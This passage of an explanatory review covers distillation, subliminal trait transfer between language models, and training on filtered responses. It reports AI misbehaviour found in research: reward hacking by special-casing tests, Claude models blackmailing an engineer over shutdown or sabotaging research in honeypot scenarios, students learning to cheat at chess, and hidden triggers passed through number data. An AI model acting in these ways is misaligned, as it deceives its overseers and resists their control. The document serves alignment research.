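The effect did not appear in every test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which the original model already scored 92.6%, the error rate did not rise. On the medical questions, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a weaker model, rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a student is good enough to imitate expert explanations and the answer is weak evidence of whether the explanation is true.

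The researchers do not say in the paper's main text whether they removed teacher solutions with wrong final answers, so mistakes in the training data may have contributed. A developer who reuses such a student's reasoning as training data would not solve the problem by keeping only responses with correct answers, because 37.5% of the steps in the correctly answered responses described above were wrong.

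### A model's own correct answers

Developers can also collect correct answers from the model they want to train. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared SFT on these answers with SFT on correct answers from another model. They sampled 256 responses to each of 7,500 training questions from a small maths model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, and fine-tuned it on up to eight correct responses per question. They then fine-tuned the original model on responses collected in the same way from a version that had already undergone RL on these questions.

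| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Original after SFT on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Original after SFT on the RL version's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RL version | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Training the model on its own correct answers improved its accuracy on new questions by less than one point, while training it on the RL version's correct answers improved it by 11.6 points. Both sets of answers had passed the same check, and the models that wrote them came from the same original weights. The RL version's responses were not noticeably longer, and they contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let's verify". Kim and colleagues could not identify what made these responses better training data.

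A short calculation shows why the weak result is surprising. Let π(y) be the probability that a model writes response y, and let P be the sum of π(y) over all correct responses, which is the model's chance of answering correctly. The slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of log π(y), so

average slope of log π(y) over the model's own correct responses = slope of log P.

The first step of SFT on a model's own correct answers should therefore raise its chance of being correct, as RL does. After that, SFT keeps training on the original responses, which the model can memorise, while RL scores new responses from the updated model. Memorisation would explain why accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but hardly at all on new ones.

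Kim and colleagues also asked whether a teacher's responses give a student new abilities or just make it succeed more often. A model that solves a question with probability p solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a question on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on correct responses from a stronger teacher, QwQ-32B, using only questions that the original had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 60% to 68%, but over many attempts the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. It failed all 256 attempts on seven of 18 questions that the original had solved one to four times.

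A model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did improve on this measure, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per question, compared with 56.7% for the model before distillation. Kim and colleagues conclude that new knowledge expands what a student can solve more than a new way of reasoning does. But DeepSeek trained its model on up to 800,000 responses, while Kim and colleagues trained theirs on at most 30,000, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

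### Transfer from maths to other tasks

The source of the answers may also affect what a model can do outside the subject it was trained on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same maths questions, one using SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B and the other using RL with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives each model's average score, in per cent, on four tests of each type.

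| Tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two copies scored similarly in maths but very differently on tasks that need little reasoning. Even on other reasoning, most of the gain from SFT came from a single planning test, which rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, while the programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

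The SFT copy's word choices had also moved further from the original model's. When asked to write a resignation email to a boss, the SFT copy produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, while the RL copy produced 14. The SFT copy's 158 included many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", a habit carried over from maths traces even though the email did not call for it.

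Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. But the SFT copy learned from another model's text, while the RL copy learned from its own, so both the training method and the author of the text differed. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that the author can matter even when the method stays the same, though they tested only maths.

### Dip and recovery

Ren and colleagues reply that SFT on maths can improve other abilities too, if training lasts long enough. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on correct maths traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, their results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in maths, small gains in other reasoning, and worse instruction following. They then continued for eight passes. The table gives average scores over three random seeds, in per cent.

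| Training steps | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Tokens per instruction-following response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 (one pass) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

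All three scores fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting values. The scores probably fell because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. The researchers limited responses to 32,768 tokens, and the average length at step 20 was 28,300. The model seems to have learned to keep reasoning before it learned how to finish. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 got stuck on a difficult equation and ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake, noticed that two methods gave different results, and found and corrected the error.

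Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. A model that saw 2,500 examples eight times scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one that saw 20,000 examples once. But scores fell again, even in maths, with twice as many passes and a constant high learning rate.

The quality of the solutions also mattered. Ren and colleagues compared training on Qwen3-32B's short final solutions with training on short human solutions to the same maths questions, with no long traces in either set. The human solutions often left out steps. The student model's programming score rose from 37.5% to 40.3% with Qwen3-32B's solutions and fell to 20.4% with the human ones. Training on long traces from a simple arithmetic game raised its MATH500 score from 77.8% to 91.5%, so a student can benefit from seeing how to search for a solution even when the problems teach it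 little mathematics.

The last condition Ren and colleagues give is a capable base model. A version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, trained on the same maths traces, became slightly worse at both maths and programming. Its responses stayed long, and one repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times. Size alone was not enough, since InternLM2.5-20B gained little from the arithmetic game despite being larger than Qwen3-14B.

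### What the two studies leave open

Short training can explain some of the losses that Huan and colleagues found, but probably not all of them. Their SFT copy's score for recognising false statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, whereas in Ren and colleagues' experiment the score on a test of the same name rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after only one pass. The same base model had different starting scores in the two experiments, which suggests that the teams ran the test differently. Ren and colleagues also did not use two of the other tests on which the SFT copy had scored lower.

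Recovery also varied by model. After the same eight passes, instruction following ended above its starting value in Qwen3-14B, but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% in InternLM2.5-20B and from 55.2% to 42.3% in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The latter two models improved greatly in maths and programming. Good traces and long training can therefore broadly improve reasoning while harming other abilities.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on their maths questions for as many weight updates as SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general tasks were mixed. But their RL raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 14.7% to 19.7%, whereas Huan and colleagues' RL had raised it from 13.0% to 55.7%. The RL in this comparison was evidently weak, just as the SFT in the earlier one may have been undertrained. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match total computation and that RL is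 sensitive to reward design.

Qwen3-32B's traces also gave SFT much more information to learn from than a reward gives RL. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the text, researchers could collect correct answers from the RL-trained copy, fine-tune the original model on them for long enough to get past any dip in performance, and repeat the tests outside maths. If the fine-tuned model kept its other abilities, the source of the text would explain much of the difference Huan and colleagues found. If it lost them, the training method would be the more likely cause.

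## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, came to prefer owls too, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. The only check on the data is whether each response is a correctly formatted list of numbers, so lists from the owl-loving teacher and from an ordinary model are outcome-equivalent.

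### From a system prompt to a favourite animal

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with cats and other animals:

1. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt saying that it loves cats. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, with up to ten more numbers.
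3. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining responses, without the system prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 20 times each, and counted the answers that named a cat.

With 25,800 sequences, one student named cats 87% of the time and another only 3%. The first student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

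W + BA.

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank. The correction can have at most r independent directions, and here r was 1. The researchers updated all the weights of the second student and count its 3% as no transfer.

To test whether training on any teacher's numbers would change a student's preferences, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained students on numbers from teachers with and without an animal prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of naming the target animal rose by 9.1 percentage points when the teacher had the prompt and did not rise when it had none.

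The same effect appeared in mathematical reasoning. Teacher models with an animal prompt solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and did not mention the animal. Training Gemma-3-4B on these solutions raised its probability of naming the target animal by 13.3 points on average, while the control showed no increase.

A test can easily miss a trait that a student has learned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used Qwen's default system prompt when training a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues also found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned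 the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

Cloud and colleagues mostly studied simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and Nature Asia lists this as a limitation of their work. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits.

A teacher model learned to count letters in strings of words, then answered 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student model trained on those answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%.

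Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its students were trained only on numbers, but they answered 23.5% of such questions in French and never did so when the name was male or missing. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat.

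The French and chess students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as the numbers it wrote. A student that learned the French rule from the written numbers alone needed about 3.4 million examples before it gave its first French answers.

### Why matching any output can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why this happens. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent to lower some loss L, which could measure how rarely the model names owls. The student then takes a small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any inputs. When the steps are small enough for a first-order approximation to hold, the student's step cannot raise its value of L.

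To see why, let d be the direction that lowers L fastest, so that the teacher's new weights are θ + εd for a small number ε. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each weight affects each output on a given input. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εJd. If the student reduces the average squared difference by gradient descent, its weights change by

Δ = ηε × (average of JᵀJd),

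where η > 0 sets the size of the step. Since the slope of L is −d, the loss L changes by about

−d · Δ = −ηε × (average of ‖Jd‖²).

A squared length is never negative, so L cannot rise. L falls if the teacher's step changed the output on at least one of the student's inputs. The inputs do not have to be about owls.

The example with features 3y and y shows why the starting weights matter. The loss is (3w1 + w2 − 1)², and the teacher's first step takes it from (0, 0) to (0.06, 0.02). The teacher then outputs 0.04 on the unfamiliar input (1, −1). A student that also starts at (0, 0) can match this output by moving to (0.02, −0.02). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but its loss on the teacher's task still falls from 1 to 0.92. A student that starts at (0.1, 0) can match the output by moving to (0.07, 0.03), but its loss rises from 0.49 to 0.58.

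The proof requires that both models have the same design and the same weights just before the teacher's training, that both steps are small, and that the student learns from the teacher's full outputs by plain gradient descent. The experiments with language models break most of these conditions. The teacher usually gets its preference from a system prompt, and the student takes many steps, often learning from sampled numbers. The theorem also gives no minimum for the improvement, so it cannot predict how often a student will name owls.

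A simpler experiment comes closer to meeting the conditions. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes training a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits while giving it some extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), such students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although they had seen no digits in training. On 78% of steps, matching the extra outputs pushed the weights in a direction that also helped with digits. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one that would help most with digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, so the transfer came from a small bias that built up over many steps.

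### Explanations in language models

Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of preferences to *divergence tokens*, which appear at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training on these positions alone preserves the transfer, and leaving them out weakens it. An early explanation relied instead on *entangled tokens*, pairs of tokens whose probabilities rise together. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions in its internal activity, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number such as 087. Training on that number could then raise the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred without entangled tokens.

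Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a student gets from numbers to owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity. They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

- teacher's vector = average activity with the animal prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt
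- student's vector = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before it, both with a neutral prompt.

The two vectors became closely aligned during training, but not when the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from its activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its preference, so the vector accounts for much of the effect but not all.

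This explanation predicts that a preference will transfer only if adding the teacher's vector to the original model produces that preference. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect and the amount of transfer had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of these preferences transferred. But a vector with no effect does not rule out transfer, because Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, using rank-1 LoRA and a carefully chosen learning rate.

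A single steering vector also does not reproduce everything that students learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and a student learned part of this skill from unrelated text. They then optimised a steering vector directly for the task. On ordinary test inputs, the vector explained 39% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student explained 38%. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

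In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) ask why an animal prompt changes the numbers. The link could be meaningful. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. The link could also come from accidental connections among the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, expecting the noise to weaken meaningful connections and add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation.

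Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding one, not when they had used a system prompt. The two teams looked for different patterns. Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured how the teacher's own prompt changed its activity on number tasks. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from a teacher with a system prompt, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

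The explanations are otherwise largely compatible. Blank and colleagues themselves propose that a steering vector has both meaningful effects and accidental effects specific to one model. Filtering removes text that shows the meaningful effects, and the student learns the vector from the accidental effects that remain.

### Why training settings change the result

Adding one vector is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences, so Feng and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour simple changes strengthen transfer. In one run with 10,000 sequences, a student with rank-128 LoRA never named cats. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight changes small, the student named cats 78% of the time.

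More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different sequences, the preference transferred strongly even when the researchers updated all the weights. When they instead repeated 10,000 sequences 40 times, it transferred much less strongly at higher ranks. Each new sequence adds to what the model would have to memorise, while a description of how the teacher writes numbers stays the same length. In Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity bias, more data can make a learner switch rules for the same reason.

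These results explain some earlier disagreements. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. They called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA because transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues also achieved transfer with plain SGD from 100,000 different sequences, though not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer needs an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

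Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer at each rank, so their transfer rates are better evidence of how much can transfer than of how much usually does. When they chose it by held-out loss instead, little of the preference for owls or dogs transferred at any rank.

### Whether teacher and student need the same weights

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and the Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill. Hadley and Gultepe argue that teacher and student must share starting weights for a trait to pass, because otherwise they would not share the accidental connections.

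Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits can transfer between models that don't share weights. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their starting weights, their pretraining data or both. They trained teacher models to prefer an animal and had them write numbers, then trained student models on those numbers under many settings. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and the median increase among those students in percentage points.

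| Teacher and student | Pythia, share | Pythia, increase | OLMo, share | OLMo, increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "different data" means the same data in another order, and for OLMo it means another collection of text. In every row, far more students beat all the controls than would be expected by chance. Preferences also transferred between Pythia and OLMo models. But the increases were much smaller than between copies of the same model. The medians also leave out students that did not beat the controls. The largest increases between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

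Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers from the original Llama model.

### How the results fit together

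The theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for transfer, so transfer between different models does not contradict it. The condition concerns the weights just before fine-tuning. Two Pythia models that start pretraining with the same random weights but are trained on the data in a different order have different weights by then, so they do not meet it. Only the first row of the table meets the condition, and it has the strongest transfer.

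Some signals may also work in more than one model. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then made new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so the order of the numbers contained no information. Pythia students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual animal preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers had removed most of the transfer in larger chat models by shuffling numbers across responses. A student with different weights can also learn the frequencies, but Tang and colleagues do not explain why these would lead it to prefer the same animal.

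Text on broader subjects can contain clues that any model may recognise. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. The researchers had removed references to the subject, but Feng and colleagues found that about one response in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a related word such as "grace" or "reverence". After they generated new data and filtered it with another language model, student models named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the transfer between families was therefore probably ordinary learning from faint clues in the text's meaning.

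A student trained on next-token probabilities may also get direct information about the trait. Tang and colleagues had students write text without animal words and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a related experiment, they kept only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names from them. Almost nothing transferred from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one, but there was still some transfer between copies of the same model.

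Traits sometimes transfer between different models, so a failure between one pair does not rule out transfer between others. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but picked up little from them. Copies of one model from different points in pretraining also differed in how well they worked as teachers and as students. Most of the evidence suggests that shared weights make transfer through numbers much stronger but are not essential.

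### Reducing transfer

Yanagisawa and colleagues used a KL penalty, one of the remedies that Kaczér and colleagues tested against emergent misalignment. They applied it at full strength during the first pass through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero. Across five models trained on maths solutions, the probability of naming the target animal rose by an average of 0.85 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. The models' maths scores improved by 22.2 points, almost as much as the 23.0 points without the penalty, although Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less. Applying penalties late in training worked less well, and rewording the problems or freezing some of the model's layers was also less reliable.

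This KL penalty weakens transfer, whereas Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the weights strengthen it. Penalties on the weights favour a simple correction but still let the student imitate the teacher's numbers, while a KL penalty directly opposes the changes in probability that the student would imitate. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because a stronger KL penalty increased transfer in another of Feng and colleagues' experiments, in which students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

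Developers who know the trait can mention it in the system prompt during training and leave it out afterwards. The prompt may already account for the teacher's unusual numbers, so the student has less to learn. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every prompt that mentioned owls, including one about hating them, stopped students from learning to love owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also found that such prompts must name the trait precisely. Rewording the training prompts had a weaker effect, but it required no knowledge of the trait and barely reduced the student's abilities.

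### Judging a dataset by its content

Filters that look for a trait in the text can miss it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested student models trained on ordinary text that had been paraphrased by teacher models with animal preferences. Two of the five preferences transferred strongly, even though two automated judges and a keyword filter had screened the paraphrases. The researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning between these paraphrases and those written by a neutral model.

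The same data can also have different effects depending on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues' 25,800 sequences produced a strong preference for cats with one training method and none with another. To predict a dataset's effect, a developer would therefore need to know which model wrote it, which model will train on it, and how that model will be trained. Hidden transfer could also contribute to ordinary differences between teachers, so researchers have to consider it when they compare datasets with the same actions but different reasoning.

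In principle, the data can reveal the teacher's prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, consider the average loss of the original model on the teacher's responses when it has some system prompt s. If s* is the teacher's prompt, this loss is

(a constant) + (average KL divergence between the model's outputs under s* and under s).

The KL divergence is zero when the outputs are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can give a lower loss than s*. Searching every possible prompt is impossible, but Hu and colleagues developed an approximate search that uses the original model. This search identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while a search in which another language model read examples and proposed prompts never identified it.

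Their method also detected the trait in datasets that had not passed it on to the students trained on them. Some of those students did acquire it when the researchers trained them differently, so testing one student cannot show that a dataset is harmless.

Tests should also cover traits related to the one a developer suspects. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that training a model on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of traits and training conditions, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

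## The same action with different reasons

Two responses can take the same action but give different reasons for it. For example, a model can write honest code straight away, or consider cheating on the tests and then decide against it. A check that looks only at the code accepts both responses.

Two experiments tested what models learn from the parts of a response besides the action. In both, researchers had a model write responses with an added instruction in its system prompt, kept only the responses with the desired action, and deleted the instruction before training. The instruction encouraged cheating in one experiment and ethical conduct in the other. The trained models moved towards what the deleted instruction had encouraged.

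### Honest code that led to more cheating

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing, which means returning the listed answer for that particular input. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a check while defeating its purpose.

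In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this instruction, the model special-cased in 28% of its responses. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, used another language model to remove the special-cased solutions, and removed two or three more by hand. That left 146 honest responses, each with a reasoning trace and a solution.

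They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses without the instruction and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model special-cased significantly more often than before. Another copy, trained on the same responses with the instruction left in, special-cased less often. Both copies were trained on identical responses, so the difference between them must come from deleting the instruction. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so they were not out of distribution.

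The traces suggest an explanation. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test, then settled on correct code. Such reasoning is unsurprising when the prompt asks the model to pass the tests at any cost, but without that request the model has to learn to bring up the idea on its own.

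The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often special-cased before this training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more special-casing than training with it.

A simple calculation shows how the same data can push models in opposite directions. If a model never special-cases without considering it first, then

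P(special-cases) = P(considers it) × P(special-cases, given that it considers it).

Training on these responses can raise the first factor in a model that rarely considers special-casing. It should lower the second, because every trace ends in an honest solution. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | Considers special-casing | Then does it | Special-cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers it, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
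| The same model after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Often considers it, before training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| The same model after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on special-cased solutions. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model can learn to special-case only when told to. The experiment covers one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack their rewards today.

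### Declining to misbehave, with more ethical reasoning

The AI company Anthropic found a similar effect with good behaviour. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios in which they acted on their own, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in three such "honeypots", which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

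The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and had Claude respond to them. A language model removed every response in which Claude misbehaved, which left about 10,000 transcripts totaling 30 million tokens. Training on these transcripts reduced the misbehavior rate only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right action in a situation much like the test. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL worked even worse.

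The researchers then sampled new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They again removed responses with bad actions, deleted the extra instruction, and trained on the rest. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. Results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

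The two sets of responses differed mainly in how much ethical reasoning they contained. Those written without the instruction also gave reasons, but fewer and less developed ones. In one of these, an AI that inspected ships' propellers declined to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and might create risks. In a response written with the instruction, an AI listed its obligations, noted that changing the performance data would falsify records, and planned to object openly to an unfair measure of its work.

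"Reasons" here means explanations that the user can read. In all of these datasets, Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the private trace that Claude can write before it responds. Azarbal and colleagues' dataset, in contrast, consisted of traces followed by code.

### Learning from advice to other people

Training on scenarios this close to the test can teach a model to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, suggests different rules for reversible and risky measures, and recommends involving the people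 who run the grid.

This dataset had 3 million tokens, but it worked about as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each response with instructions to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. It then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full dataset. When they skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

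| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions only | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment covering many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. Released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had no honeypot training. These models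 differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison by Kutasov and colleagues is better evidence.

### Reasons or generally better responses

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their better datasets did not change only the reasons. In the honeypots, two responses counted as the same action if neither took the bait, even if one AI silently carried on and the other reported the problem. The instruction explicitly encouraged openness and deference, so it probably changed what the AI did as well as how it explained itself. In the advice dataset, the final rewrite could change the advice itself.

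Anthropic's two accounts also describe the 3% dataset differently. *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter one, attributes the improvement to rewriting the responses to include ethical deliberation. The longer account describes sampling new responses under the extra instruction. A rewritten response could keep the same action and change only the explanation, but a new sample can differ in every respect.

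A smaller study, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), separated some of these influences. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems whose solutions ended with a boxed answer. The examples fit both the rule "box every answer" and the rule "box answers to maths problems". The researchers put different sentences before the solutions and measured how often the trained model boxed its answers to questions unrelated to maths.

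| Sentence before each training solution | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

Stating the broad rule made the model apply it broadly. But a control sentence that never mentioned boxes produced more than half of the effect. The researchers cannot explain why, but they suggest that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. Without this control, they might have attributed the whole increase to the stated reason.

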